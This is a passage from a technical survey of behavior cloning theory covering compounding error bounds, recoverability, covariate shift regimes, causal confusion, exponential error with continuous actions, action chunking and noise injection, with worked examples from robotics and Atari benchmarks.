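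Xu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They fine-tuned one model on 140 failures from altered demonstrations and another on 140 failures from ordinary runs of a policy, with the same number of failures per task. Both models also received the same successful examples and 7,500 training steps. The average gap between the values given to successful and failing actions was 0.124 for the first model and 0.014 for the second. The number of failures can't explain this difference, but the test failures also came from altered demonstrations, which favours the first model, and the two sets of training failures differed in how and when the failures happened.

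In *PlayWorld* (2026), training a model on a robot's own play instead of human demonstrations helped most with events that demonstrations tend to lack. The model trained on play had 20% lower squared error when an object slipped, but only 2% lower error on successes.

Changes to the model or its training can also help without new data. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six existing models equal numbers of training updates on either expert data or a broader mixture of actions. The broader data reduced every model's error by 19 to 48%. On a subset of ten tasks, it cut the error of their own model from 0.0352 to 0.0264. Adding two training objectives then cut the error to 0.0193 on the same data. One trains the model's internal features to predict the gripper's movement. The other trains the model to reproduce the difference between the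 outcomes of two actions taken from the same starting image.

Whether a model follows commands also depends on how they enter it. In *Action Forcing* (2026), a model that received commands only as extra input tokens matched the recorded motion well but failed when the researchers reversed the commands, because it had learned to continue the motion already visible in the video. A version that also used the commands to rescale its internal signals followed them.

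Coverage therefore affects performance separately from the amount of data, since the best-controlled comparisons hold that amount equal and still find a difference. But calling the failures inherent to narrow data goes too far, because better objectives and inputs reduce them without changing the data. Hansen and Wang trained only one size of model, so they can't rule out that a larger one would hallucinate less.

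### Random play that never gets far

Varied actions are useful, but a player who acts at random rarely reaches the later stages of a game. Mutual information averages only over the states in the data, so random play can provide the maximum information about actions near the start and none about actions later on. Suppose that finishing a stage takes 20 correct choices in a row between two actions. A random player succeeds about once in a million attempts, while a player who errs 5% of the time succeeds in 36% of attempts.

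Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, had to deal with this when collecting 100,000 steps from each of 26 Atari games. Random play doesn't reach the later stages of games such as Hero, Frostbite and Qbert. A deterministic expert does reach them, but Kim notes that a world model trained on its data typically collapses once a policy strays slightly from the expert's path. Kim therefore used a trained expert and replaced its action with a random one at step i with probability

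1 − log₁₀(1 + i)/5.

This probability starts at 1, falls to 0.4 after 1,000 steps and is close to 0 at the end. It averages about 9% over the whole dataset, so most of the data is skilled play with occasional random actions. Policies trained entirely inside the world models closed a median of 77% of the gap between random play and expert play. This shows that the mixture works, but Kim did not train models on purely random or purely expert data to test whether it works better than either.

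Bateman and colleagues found that in Four Rooms, random actions were the best source of data when episodes began at positions spread evenly over the grid. Random actions did much worse when every episode began in the same place, because the agent seldom left the first room. Most of their advantage had come from the choice of starting states, which researchers can set freely in a simulator but usually not on a real robot.

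## How a cloned policy drifts away from its training data

Expert demonstrations give a cloned policy no examples of what to do after a mistake. The resulting loss of reward depends on how often the clone makes a first mistake and what happens next. In the older analysis, this loss can grow with the square of the horizon, while in a newer one it grows only linearly, or not at all if the total reward has a fixed cap. The newer analysis assumes more about the policy class, and a clone can still drift badly where that assumption fails.

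### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that a clone's errors can compound. Suppose the expert is deterministic, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with the expert in a fraction e of the states the expert visits. Let e_t be this fraction at step t, so e is the average of e₁, …, e_H.

Now run the expert and the clone side by side with the same luck. Their episodes are identical until the first disagreement. Up to that point the clone has met only the expert's states, so the probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most e_t. From then on, the clone may lose every remaining reward, of which there are H − t + 1. Adding up the steps gives

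loss ≤ H e₁ + (H − 1) e₂ + … + e_H ≤ H × (e₁ + … + e_H) = H² e.

Suppose the clone in the road example steers wrongly on 1% of road steps and an episode lasts 100 steps. In the staying version, Lobel and Parr's formula gives the expected number of steps on the verge as 100 − (1 − 0.99^100)/0.01 = 36.6. The clone would be 99% accurate when tested on the expert's states, but it would lose more than a third of the reward. On average, it would lose the reward from 0.44 steps in a 10-step episode and 1.79 steps in a 20-step episode, about four times as much for twice the horizon. This growth slows once the clone has left the road in most episodes.

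*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites two examples in which loss grows quadratically with the horizon H. In one, the loss reaches exactly H²e if the expert's own cost is zero. This can happen when a clone errs only on the first step of 10% of its 100-step episodes and loses all reward in those episodes. Its average error e is then 0.1%, and its average loss is 10. The other example, by Kääriäinen, concerns a predictor that continues a sequence from its own previous output. If it errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous symbol, it can make an average of 28.7 mistakes over 100 symbols when it relies on its own output. One wrong symbol makes the following ones wrong until another error happens to cancel it.

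### Recoverability

In the returning version of the road, the same clone spends an average of only 0.98 steps on the verge. Its error rate on the expert's states is still 1%, but each error loses much less reward. A task is more recoverable the less return one wrong action loses if the expert takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues call the largest such loss u. In the returning version, u is 1. In the staying version it is 99, because a wrong turn at the first step loses the reward of every later step.

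They prove that

loss ≤ u × H × e_clone,

where e_clone is the rate of disagreement in the states that the clone itself visits. The proof uses hybrid episodes, like the simulation lemma, but here the clone acts first and the expert takes over. Neighbouring hybrids differ in a single decision, which costs at most u times the probability that the clone disagrees at that step. If the expert can get back to normal within a few steps, u doesn't grow with the horizon.

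A clone can still lose many steps when u is small. Suppose the verge has two actions: one returns the car to the road and the other leaves it where it is. An expert would return at once, so u is still 1. But the perfect driver's record has no examples from the verge, and a clone that chooses the wrong action there stays for the rest of the episode. It again loses 36.6 steps. The bound still holds because e_clone, the error rate in the clone's own states, is now 37%, but a test on held-out demonstrations measures only the 1% error rate. To measure or reduce e_clone, the learner needs expert actions in the states the clone visits, and DAgger collects them.

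### Whole episodes instead of single steps

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra showed that cloning with log loss can avoid the quadratic growth. They assume realizability, meaning that the policy class Π contains the expert's policy. Their analysis treats a whole episode as one example. An episode's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the world's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every candidate policy, so the candidate with the lowest total log loss also makes the recorded episodes most likely.

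For deterministic policies, a counting argument shows why the horizon drops out. Suppose a candidate departs from the expert at least once in a fraction p of episodes. It agrees with the expert throughout n recorded episodes with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most exp(−pn). The probability that any such candidate fits the whole record is therefore at most |Π| exp(−pn). Setting this equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the clone departs from the expert in at most a fraction

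p = ln(|Π|/δ) / n

of episodes. With a million candidates, 1,000 episodes and δ = 1%, p is 1.8%.

Leaving the demonstrated path can reduce an episode's reward by at most R, the largest total reward an episode can give. If this happens with probability p, the expected loss is at most Rp. If each of the H steps in an episode can give a reward of 1, R equals H and the bound grows linearly with the horizon. With p = 0.018, it rises from 1.8 over 100 steps to 18 over 1,000. If the whole episode can give at most 1, for instance for reaching a destination, the bound does not depend on the horizon.

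The older argument gives a much worse bound for the same clone because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. It first uses the 1.8% limit on p to limit e to 1.8%, which e reaches when the clone errs at every step of a few episodes, perhaps because it ignores snow. It then lets p be as large as He, which p reaches when every error falls in a different episode. Applying both limits, instead of bounding p directly, gives H²e = 184, more than the 100 available.

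The last step, from p to a loss of Hp, is still tight because an early departure in the staying version loses almost everything. The bound H²e is also still correct and cannot be improved in general when the per-step error is all we know about a clone.

Parameter sharing matters because it affects the size of the policy class. A policy shares parameters across time if it uses the same rule at every step, as a neural network does when its only input is the state. If the learner instead picks one of 1,000 rules separately for each of 100 steps, the class has 1,000^100 members. The natural logarithm of its size rises from 6.9 to 691, which brings back the second factor of H.

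Twenty perfect drives of 100 steps each contain 2,000 correct steering actions. If one rule covers every step, a rule that errs 1% of the time would produce this record with a probability of about two in a billion, so log loss strongly favours the expert's rule. If each step has its own rule, each rule has only 20 examples. A rule with a 1% error rate would get all 20 right with probability 0.82, so log loss only weakly favours the expert's. For finite tables of states, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that, in the worst case, error must grow quadratically with the number of steps. According to *Learning When to Stop*, this holds even if the learner can query the expert.

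When policies can be random, the analysis compares distributions over whole episodes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the result using the squared Hellinger distance,

D² = ½ Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²,

where P and Q are the probabilities of episode τ under the expert and the clone. With log loss, D² is at most of the order ln(|Π|/δ)/n. For a deterministic expert, the loss is at most of the order R × D², which matches the counting argument.

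For a stochastic expert, the upper limit on the loss is of the order R × (D + D²), so the loss shrinks as one over the square root of n. It still depends on the horizon only through R and the size of the policy class. The rate is slower because each choice gives less information about the expert. One wrong turn distinguishes a candidate from a deterministic driver, but it takes roughly 10,000 choices to tell a driver who turns left 50% of the time from one who turns left 51% of the time.

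Foster, Block and Misra tested the theory on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and on the Atari game BeamRider. They cloned expert policies from varying numbers of episodes at several horizons and found that the loss depended little on the horizon.

The guarantee applies to matching the policy that produced the data. Sriraman and colleagues study a case where the goal is instead to match a good policy, using data in which each action comes from that policy with probability 1 − η and from noise otherwise. Once η exceeds about 1/H, where H is the episode length, the number of episodes needed grows roughly as (1 − η)^(−H), and they prove that no offline method can avoid this exponential growth. When η is 10%, only about one 100-step episode in 38,000 is free of noise.

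### When the policy class does not contain the expert

Without realizability, meaning that the policy class doesn't contain the expert's policy, minimizing log loss can produce a bad policy even if the data are unlimited and the clone never drifts. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each episode consists of H yes-or-no choices that don't affect one another. The expert always chooses yes in a fraction 1/H of episodes and flips a fair coin for each choice in the rest. The policy class has one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. The clone chooses yes with probability σ(θ) in the rare episodes and σ(θ/√H) in the common ones, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

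Setting θ to 0 makes every choice a fair coin flip, which is exactly right in the common episodes, but minimizing log loss selects θ = 1. For H = 100, this raises the probability of yes in the rare episodes from 0.5 to 0.73. These episodes are only 1% of the data, but each contributes 100 terms to the loss, so the change lowers the average loss per episode by 0.38. In the common episodes, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.525, which raises the average loss by only 0.12.

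The clone gains almost nothing from this trade. It still has only a 1 in 40 trillion chance of producing the expert's 100 yeses, and it now imitates the expert less well in 99% of episodes. The squared Hellinger distance from the expert is about 4 times as large for θ = 1 as for θ = 0 when H is 100, and about 300 times as large when H is 10,000.

*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) points out that the effect of the horizon depends on how the distance between distributions is measured. Log loss minimises the KL divergence, which heavily penalises a model for assigning a tiny probability to an event that occurs, so θ = 1 is the better fit by that measure. Other estimators keep the Hellinger error within a constant factor of the best policy's, but they need a search that may be infeasible. Jiang and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can reduce the factor from order H to order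 √H for a class of models that includes this one. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm that must return a policy from the class can do better at every dimension.

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that a clone's error depends strongly on the horizon in partially observed tasks, where the clone lacks information that the expert uses. Foster, Block and Misra had found little such dependence in similar tasks when the policy class could match the expert. This suggests that misspecification, where the policy class doesn't contain the expert's policy, may be a more fundamental cause of horizon dependence than limited data.

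### Three regimes of covariate shift

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) sorts cloning problems by whether the policy class contains the expert and whether the expert's data covers the states the clone visits. It measures coverage with C, the largest ratio of the clone's occupancy to the expert's in any state. C is defined over states alone because every recorded state comes with the expert's action. The paper assumes unlimited data, so any remaining error arises because the policy class does not contain the expert.

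| Regime | Class contains the expert | C over states | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Any | 0 |
| Goldilocks | No | Finite | The smaller of HCue and H²e |
| Hard | No | Infinite | H²e |

The Goldilocks limit follows from the recoverability bound, since coverage ensures that e_clone is at most C × e.

A drive past a traffic light illustrates this regime. The light is green for 50 steps and then red for 50. The expert accelerates on green and brakes on red, and the state consists of the light's colour and the previous action. A clone that starts out accelerating and always repeats its previous action is wrong on the expert's record only at the step where the light changes, so e is 1%. When the clone drives, it never brakes, so it is wrong on all 50 red steps. The state "red light, was accelerating" makes up 1% of the expert's record and 50% of the clone's drive, so C is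 50. If the loss counts disagreements with the expert, u is 1 and HCue is 50, which equals the number of errors the clone makes.

Suppose the only other rule in the class uses the light but misreads it 3% of the time. The copying rule has the lower error on the record, 1% against 3%, no matter how many drives the record contains, so training picks it. In use, though, the copying rule makes 50 errors, while the other rule makes about 3. Weighting each recorded state by how much more often the copying clone visits it would make training pick the other rule, because the single step where the light changes would count 50 times and raise the copying rule's error to 50%.

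Spencer and colleagues propose a family of algorithms called ALICE, one of which uses this weighting. This algorithm runs the current clone in a simulator to see which states the clone visits, reweights the expert's recorded examples, retrains the clone and repeats. With accurate weights, the loss is at most uHe, where e is now the weighted error. The algorithm needs no new expert actions, but it can't supply the right action for a state the expert never visited. In the Hard regime, the clone therefore needs further help from the expert.

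They suspect that many real problems belong to the Goldilocks regime, but found that the standard benchmarks do not. With 25 expert episodes, plain cloning scored 5,349 on Walker2d, against the expert's 5,496, and came within the expert's margin of error on almost all of the seven tasks they report. Walker2d is also one of the tasks Foster, Block and Misra used, so the lack of horizon dependence they found there is weak evidence about the harder regimes.

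### Shortcut features

The previous action is a shortcut feature because it predicts the expert's actions well in the demonstrations but poorly when the clone is in control. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can fit the demonstrations by braking whenever the light is on. When the clone drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it doesn't start braking. Masking the dashboard forces the same network to use the view of the road instead. Causal confusion is this mistake of relying on an effect or correlate of the expert's action instead of its cause.

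De Haan and colleagues tested the effect of adding the previous action to a network's input in several control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, they drew a small symbol for it on the screen. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without the extra input, and all reached nearly zero error on held-out expert data. The networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered the validation loss but also lowered the score.

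Wang and colleagues trained cloned driving policies on overhead images, with and without the car's past positions. The policy with history predicted held-out actions better, but when driving it covered 46% less distance, needed more than twice as many interventions and had almost twice as many collisions as the one without.

Removing the input that a policy uses as a shortcut is not always enough. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), which trains a drone policy, the shortcut is the last velocity command. Without that input, the policy relied on the measured velocity, which carries much of the same information. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) shows that a policy can also infer the previous action from a series of observations.

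As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of the input features. They then find the best subset by running the resulting policies and comparing their rewards, or by asking the expert about states where the policies' actions differ. The demonstrations alone aren't enough to identify the best subset if several fit them equally well.

Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal diagnosis because the clone in de Haan and colleagues' experiments observes everything that influences the expert, so there is no hidden common cause. With unlimited data that include every combination of inputs, a sufficiently flexible clone would learn the right rule. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to covariate shift, made worse by limited data or a misspecified model. They report that stronger optimisation and different model classes gave reasonable results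 in experiments where cloning had seemed weak. They agree that a true hidden cause would produce failures even with unlimited data.

The two accounts are compatible in the dashboard light example. If the record includes moments when the driver starts to brake and the light is still off, a flexible clone can learn from those moments, though they may be rare. If the light is on in every recorded braking step, the road and the light predict braking equally well, and more recordings of the same kind will not help the clone distinguish them.

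### What more demonstrations can change

More demonstrations from the same expert provide more examples of the same situations in the same proportions. In the Easy regime this is enough, because even a rare situation eventually appears often enough to rule out every wrong policy. The demonstrations don't need to cover the verge, even if the clone's C remains infinite, because the clone goes there less often as it improves.

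In the Goldilocks regime, larger samples measure each rule's error more precisely without changing which rule has the lowest error. At the traffic light, the copying rule still has the lowest error after a million drives. A better light detector, reweighting, or more recordings of lights changing would help. In the Hard regime, the missing states have a share of zero, so they stay missing however many drives are recorded. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) treats imperfect training as a separate source of error, since a search can miss a good policy that the class contains.

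A poor choice of inputs can also cause a problem that more data does not fix. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, train a small network to correct a large robot policy while a person supervises. The network learns to predict the person's action minus the large policy's action. They prove that if the network receives the large policy's action as an input and can represent any function of its inputs, this task is equivalent to cloning the person from scratch. The network can cancel the large policy's action exactly, so it has to learn the whole task instead of a small correction. More data could in principle make it a good clone, but would not remove the equivalence. They therefore withhold the large policy's action from the small network.

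When actions are continuous, a cloned policy can drift from the expert even if the policy class is realizable and the dataset is large. The argument for deterministic experts relies on counting the episodes in which the clone ever departs from the expert. But a clone that predicts steering angles departs slightly at almost every step, and in some systems those small differences grow exponentially.

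## Continuous actions: exponential error even when the expert is fully covered

The linear bound of Foster, Block and Misra is little use when actions are real numbers. If the expert steers 2 degrees and the clone steers 2.0001, the clone has already departed from the expert, and under the bound it could then lose the whole return.

### Why exact matches are out of reach

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can fail to match the expert exactly even in a very easy learning problem. The expert's action is a function of a single number z between 0 and 1, and the function's slope never exceeds 1. The learner sees the exact action at n random values of z. It can then predict the action at other values to within about 1/n, but in the worst case it has no chance of predicting the action exactly, however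 large n is.

The proof builds the expert's function from more than n cosine waves with random weights. The examples give only n equations, too few to determine the weights. The action at a new z could therefore still take a continuous range of values, so any single guess has probability zero of being right.

The usual distances between distributions fail for the same reason. Total variation counts a near miss as a complete miss, as it did for dynamics models, and so does the Hellinger distance. The KL divergence is infinite. A learner can still reduce the numerical gap between its action and the expert's, but the harm from a small gap depends on how the environment's state changes in response.

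### Stability with and without feedback

Control theorists describe this using stability. Take two runs of the same system, with states x_t and x′_t and actions a_t and a′_t. The system is exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants b ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, for any two runs,

‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ b ρ^t ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + b Σ ρ^(t−k) ‖a_k − a′_k‖, summed over k = 1, …, t.

The effects of a different starting state and of each difference in action fade over time. If both runs start in the same state and their actions never differ by more than Δ, the distance between their states never exceeds bΔ/(1 − ρ).

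Open-loop stability means the inequality holds when the actions are inputs, with no policy reacting to the state. Closed-loop stability means it holds when a policy chooses the actions and a_k is a disturbance added to its choice. A ball in a bowl is stable in open loop, while a broom balanced on a palm needs a skilled hand, which can make it stable in closed loop.

Closed-loop stability under the expert means that the expert can correct small disturbances, so it resembles recoverability. It does not protect a clone, because the clone's errors are known to be small only in states the expert visits.

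The clone is safe if it, too, stabilises the real system. In that case, for costs that change gradually with the state and action, Simchowitz and colleagues bound the clone's extra cost by b(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times its total action error on the expert's states, where L is the maximum rate at which the clone's action changes with the state. But the demonstrations may not show which clones stabilise the system.

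### Two worlds with one record

The central proof uses two small linear systems, shown below with the proof's free parameter set to 0.2. The state has two coordinates, y and z, and the action has a component for each.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next y | 1.2y + 0.3z + a_y | −0.95y + 0.3z + a_y |
| Next z | −0.3y + 0.6z + a_z | 0.6z + a_z |
| Expert's a_y | −1.2y − 0.3z | 0.95y − 0.3z |
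| Expert's a_z | 0.3y | 0 |

Both worlds are stable in open loop. When each world is run with its own expert, the next y is 0 and the next z is 0.6z. If a demonstration starts with y = 0, then y stays at 0 and the recorded actions are a_y = −0.3z and a_z = 0 in either world, so the demonstration never shows how the expert responds to y.

Suppose a clone matches this record and responds to y with a_y = gy − 0.3z, for some constant g. Each step multiplies y by 1.2 + g in World 1 and by g − 0.95 in World 2. The deviation shrinks in World 1 only if g is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in World 2 only if g is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of g makes it shrink in both. The best compromise, g = −0.125, makes the deviation grow by 7.5% per step in either world, or about 1,400-fold over 100 steps. Copying the wrong world's expert makes it grow by a factor of 2.15 per step.

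A clone that always chose zero would be stable in both worlds, but it would not match the expert's −0.3z. That error would remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner had.

A clone that copies the linear rule perfectly never leaves the line y = 0, so the proof needs a source of small errors. Half of the episodes start in a separate region, where the expert's first action follows an unknown curved function. This action takes the expert exactly to y = 0, but the clone arrives at a y equal to its prediction error. More demonstrations reduce this error but do not eliminate it, and in one of the two worlds it grows at every subsequent step.

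### What the theorems cover

Let ε be a good learner's typical error on the expert's states after n demonstrations. For some problem families in the proof, ε is about 1/n. The main results are as follows, leaving out constant factors.

| Stable in open loop? | Expert's data | Clones covered | Extra cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrow | Smooth, with any noise independent of the state | At least 1.05^H × ε, up to a fixed cap |
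| Yes | Narrow | Smooth on average, with noise that may depend on the state | At least 1.05^H × ε, up to a cap that shrinks with more data |
| Not necessarily | Narrow | Any | At least 2^H × ε, up to a fixed cap |
| Not necessarily | Well spread | Smooth and deterministic | At most proportional to H × ε, plus a term for the edges of the data |

The first three rows are worst-case results. Every algorithm of the given kind fails in at least one world of the family, but not necessarily in every stable system. When ε is 1/n, the first row implies that offsetting 100 extra steps in the horizon takes about 130 times as many demonstrations, until the loss reaches the cap. The result places conditions on the clone but not on how it is trained, so it also applies to offline reinforcement learning with a known reward.

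The second row covers policies that can use randomness in cleverer ways. Suppose the next state is either 1.1x + a or −1.1x + a, and the learner does not know which. A policy can toss a coin at each step to choose between a = 1.1x and a = −1.1x. Half the time this cancels the deviation, and otherwise it multiplies it by 2.2. After ten steps, the chance that any deviation remains is 1 in 1,024. The theorem for such policies is therefore weaker, and it measures error in a way that gives extra weight to rare, large errors. Even so, at long horizons the policy's error in use, measured this way, falls more slowly with extra data than its error on the expert's states.

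Policies that use the time or the history can also avoid exponential error in this example, for instance by alternating between the two responses or working out the sign from how the state last moved. Using the time or the history is not enough to avoid it under the theorem in the third row, which requires the number of state dimensions to grow with the logarithm of the horizon. About 43 dimensions are enough for a 100-step episode.

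Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a version of their hard stable system. The cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell throughout training, but the policy performed worse when it controlled the system. Choosing actions at random did better than every policy they trained, because the system's stability kept random errors from accumulating.

### What the density ratio misses

Data recorded from the expert covers the expert's behavior as well as possible (C = 1). But Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that coverage as usually defined is not enough to prevent compounding error when actions are continuous.

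The clone's own C is infinite, as it was for the clone that might leave the road. In that case the harm was limited because more data made departures rarer. In the two-world example, the clone has a nonzero y in essentially every episode that starts in the curved region, and more data makes this deviation smaller but not rarer.

The density ratio is also infinite no matter how small y is. The learner lacks the expert's response to small changes in y, which is a slope at the edge of the data rather than the correct action in some distant state. Feature coverage comes closer to identifying this gap because it shows that y never varies in the data.

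The positive result in the last row of the table requires the expert's states to be well spread. From the second step onwards, they must have a probability density whose logarithm changes at a limited rate over some region, with little probability near the region's edge. A smooth clone with a low average error on such data must also be accurate close to the expert's path, so it responds almost correctly to small deviations. The guarantee applies if the clone's error is small enough and the expert stabilises the system in closed loop.

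If y varied even slightly in the two-world record, the learner could tell whether the expert responded with −1.2y or 0.95y. But both experts remove any deviation in y within one step, and more skilled control leaves less of this information in the record. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding noise to the expert's actions can supply the missing variation.

### Rounding the actions

Many robot policies round each action to one of a finite set of values, which makes exact matches possible again. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) find that the loss from rounding grows at most with the square of the horizon, rather than exponentially, if the system is stable and the clone's action probabilities change gradually with the state.

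Policies with Gaussian noise can meet this condition, but a deterministic policy can do so only if its action is constant, because even a tiny change of action takes the total variation distance from 0 to 1. Cao and Xie therefore relax the condition for deterministic experts by ignoring differences of up to a few rounding errors. With evenly spaced values, their guarantee then holds if the expert responds weakly enough to changes in the state.

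This does not contradict the exponential lower bounds. In World 2, an action error of size Δ at every step can move y by up to 20Δ, so the relaxed condition would require the expert's response to be below 0.05 per unit of y. The expert's actual response is 0.95 per unit, so World 2 does not meet the condition.

The choice of rounding method also matters. Rounding actions to a learned set of values can give a tiny average error on the expert's data and still lose a large share of the return in deployment. Cao and Xie give an example where this happens even though the system is stable and the original expert is smooth.

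### Action chunking

Action chunking means predicting several actions from one observation and carrying them out before observing again. In a system that is stable in open loop, this gives deviations time to fade before the policy can react to them wrongly, although the robot ignores new information in the meantime.

For example, suppose a clone copies the World 2 expert but is running in World 1, with a small deviation y and with z = 0. If it acts one step at a time, it multiplies y by 2.15 at each step, which would be a factor of 43 billion over 32 steps. If it instead plans 32 actions at once, the first action is just as wrong, but the other 31 are zero because the first would have removed the deviation in World 2. World 1's stability then reduces y to 0.81 of its original size by the end of the chunk, and the deviation keeps shrinking from one chunk to the next. With chunks of eight steps,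 the deviation still grows, but only by a factor of about 92 over 32 steps.

Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues generalises this. It assumes that the real system is stable in open loop, that a policy's actions change at a limited rate as the state changes, and that each chunk comes from a policy that would stabilise some imagined version of the system, whose dynamics can be wrong, as they are in the example. If the chunks are long enough, the total squared deviation from the expert's trajectory is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's data, and the constant does not depend on the horizon. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the stability and response constants.

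The guarantee requires the policy to execute the chunk of actions it predicts. A policy that predicts 32 actions but executes only the first reacts to the latest state at every step, so the lower bound for smooth policies still applies to it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this distinction on tool-hang, a task from the robomimic benchmark in which a simulated robot arm assembles a stand and hangs a tool on it. They first trained an expert on existing data and ran it without randomness and with full knowledge of the state, which ruled out hidden information and varied human strategies as explanations. They then trained clones on 50 or 100 successful episodes to predict different numbers of actions, and varied how many of those actions each clone carried out.

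Executing a few more actions before taking a new observation raised the success rate sharply, while predicting more actions had a smaller and less consistent effect. Very long chunks did worse, as expected when the robot goes more than a second without feedback. A fast low-level controller tracked the position commands sent to the arm. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a controller makes the system open-loop stable, which their theorem requires.

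### Other explanations for chunking

Chunking may also help for reasons other than stability. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) trained on human demonstrations and compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step based on an observation from several steps earlier. The results below are percentage success rates on tool-hang and on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks.

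| Policy | Tool-hang | Libero-90 |
|---|---|---|
| One action from the latest observation | 28.0 | 68.9 |
| Action chunks | 75.2 | 89.2 |
| Fixed delay | 51.6 | 94.0 |
| Random delay | 71.8 | 93.6 |

A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so fewer decisions can't explain its gains. Lazzati and colleagues point out that an older observation comes from a state that has had less time to drift. They prove that, even in systems where deviations do not grow by themselves, the error of an ordinary clone can grow by a factor of order 2^H. With chunks or delays of k steps, the upper bound on this factor is of order (k + 1)^(H/k). For H = 100 and k = 10, the two factors are about 10^30 and 3 × 10^10. On tool-hang, random delays work better than a fixed one, which Lazzati and colleagues attribute to an effect like averaging several models that chunking also provides.

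Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, find that compounding error matters mainly when demonstrations are scarce. In a simulated furniture-assembly task, they cloned a scripted expert whose actions depended only on what the clone could see. The clone did best carrying out four actions at a time when trained on 100 demonstrations, and one at a time when trained on 200 or more.

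Clones of human operators still benefited from longer chunks. For example, people pause, and the last two frames don't show how long a pause has lasted, so a clone that sees only those frames may never start moving again. Executing a whole chunk gets it past the pause. Giving the clone more history reduced the need for chunks. With 1,000 demonstrations from a scripted expert that imitated such habits, the best long-history policies executed fewer than four actions at a time and succeeded in 93.2% of trials, compared with 90.6% for the best short-history policy.

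Zeng and colleagues suggest that the tool-hang clones needed chunks because they were trained on so few demonstrations. Another possible reason they give is that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successes may have made the recorded actions depend on more than the current state. Their findings are compatible with the exponential lower bounds, which concern specially constructed systems, but the error appears less severe in common manipulation tasks once a few hundred demonstrations are available.

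Chunking can also do harm. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable in open loop, performance collapsed. In the worst case, no change to the policy or the training method can prevent exponential error in open-loop unstable systems, so the demonstrations have to change.

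## Adding noise to the expert's actions

Skilled experts correct deviations so quickly that their demonstrations barely show how. Noise injection creates deviations on purpose. At each step the expert chooses an action, the system executes that action plus a random disturbance, and the log records only the chosen action. The disturbance moves the system slightly off course, so the expert's next action is a correction.

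Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple version. In state x, the expert's policy π* chooses the action a = π*(x). The system executes a + σz, but the logged action is a. Here z is a random vector of length at most 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. A fixed share of the runs has no noise. The learner clones the expert from all the runs after a single round of data collection.

World 1 and World 2 produce identical records without noise, but a small disturbance is enough to tell them apart. Suppose noise adds 0.1 to a_y at one step, which makes the next y equal to 0.1. The expert's next a_y changes by −0.12 in World 1 and by +0.095 in World 2, so the learner can see which response to copy.

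### Which action to record

If the log kept the executed action instead, each label would include a new disturbance that can't be predicted from the state. In World 1 the label would be −1.2y − 0.3z plus noise about as large as y. After n steps, the learner's estimate of the expert's response to y would typically be wrong by about 1/√n, regardless of the size of the noise, so getting within 0.1 would take about 100 steps. If the label is the intended action and the expert is linear, a single disturbed step is enough to determine that response.

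Coverage theory gives a reason to record the executed action, because data with many different actions in each state keeps density ratios finite. But the resulting guarantee applies to a clone that also adds noise to its own actions. Zhang and colleagues compared training on executed actions with training on intended actions in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using only noisy runs. The larger of their two noise levels changed each of the six action components by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Clones trained on the executed actions failed badly, while those trained on the intended actions improved.

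Noise left in the labels can sometimes help. Sriraman and colleagues trained models to copy worked solutions to modular-addition problems, with corruption rates of up to 20%. A little corruption sometimes sped up learning, perhaps by exposing the model to unusual states, but more corruption in longer solutions degraded the supervision.

Adding noise to recorded observations is a different technique. *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026) pairs noisy copies of each state with the original action, and notes that these copies contain no recovery actions. In World 1, a clone trained on them would learn to ignore y, so a deviation would grow by 20% per step.

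### Why some runs must stay clean

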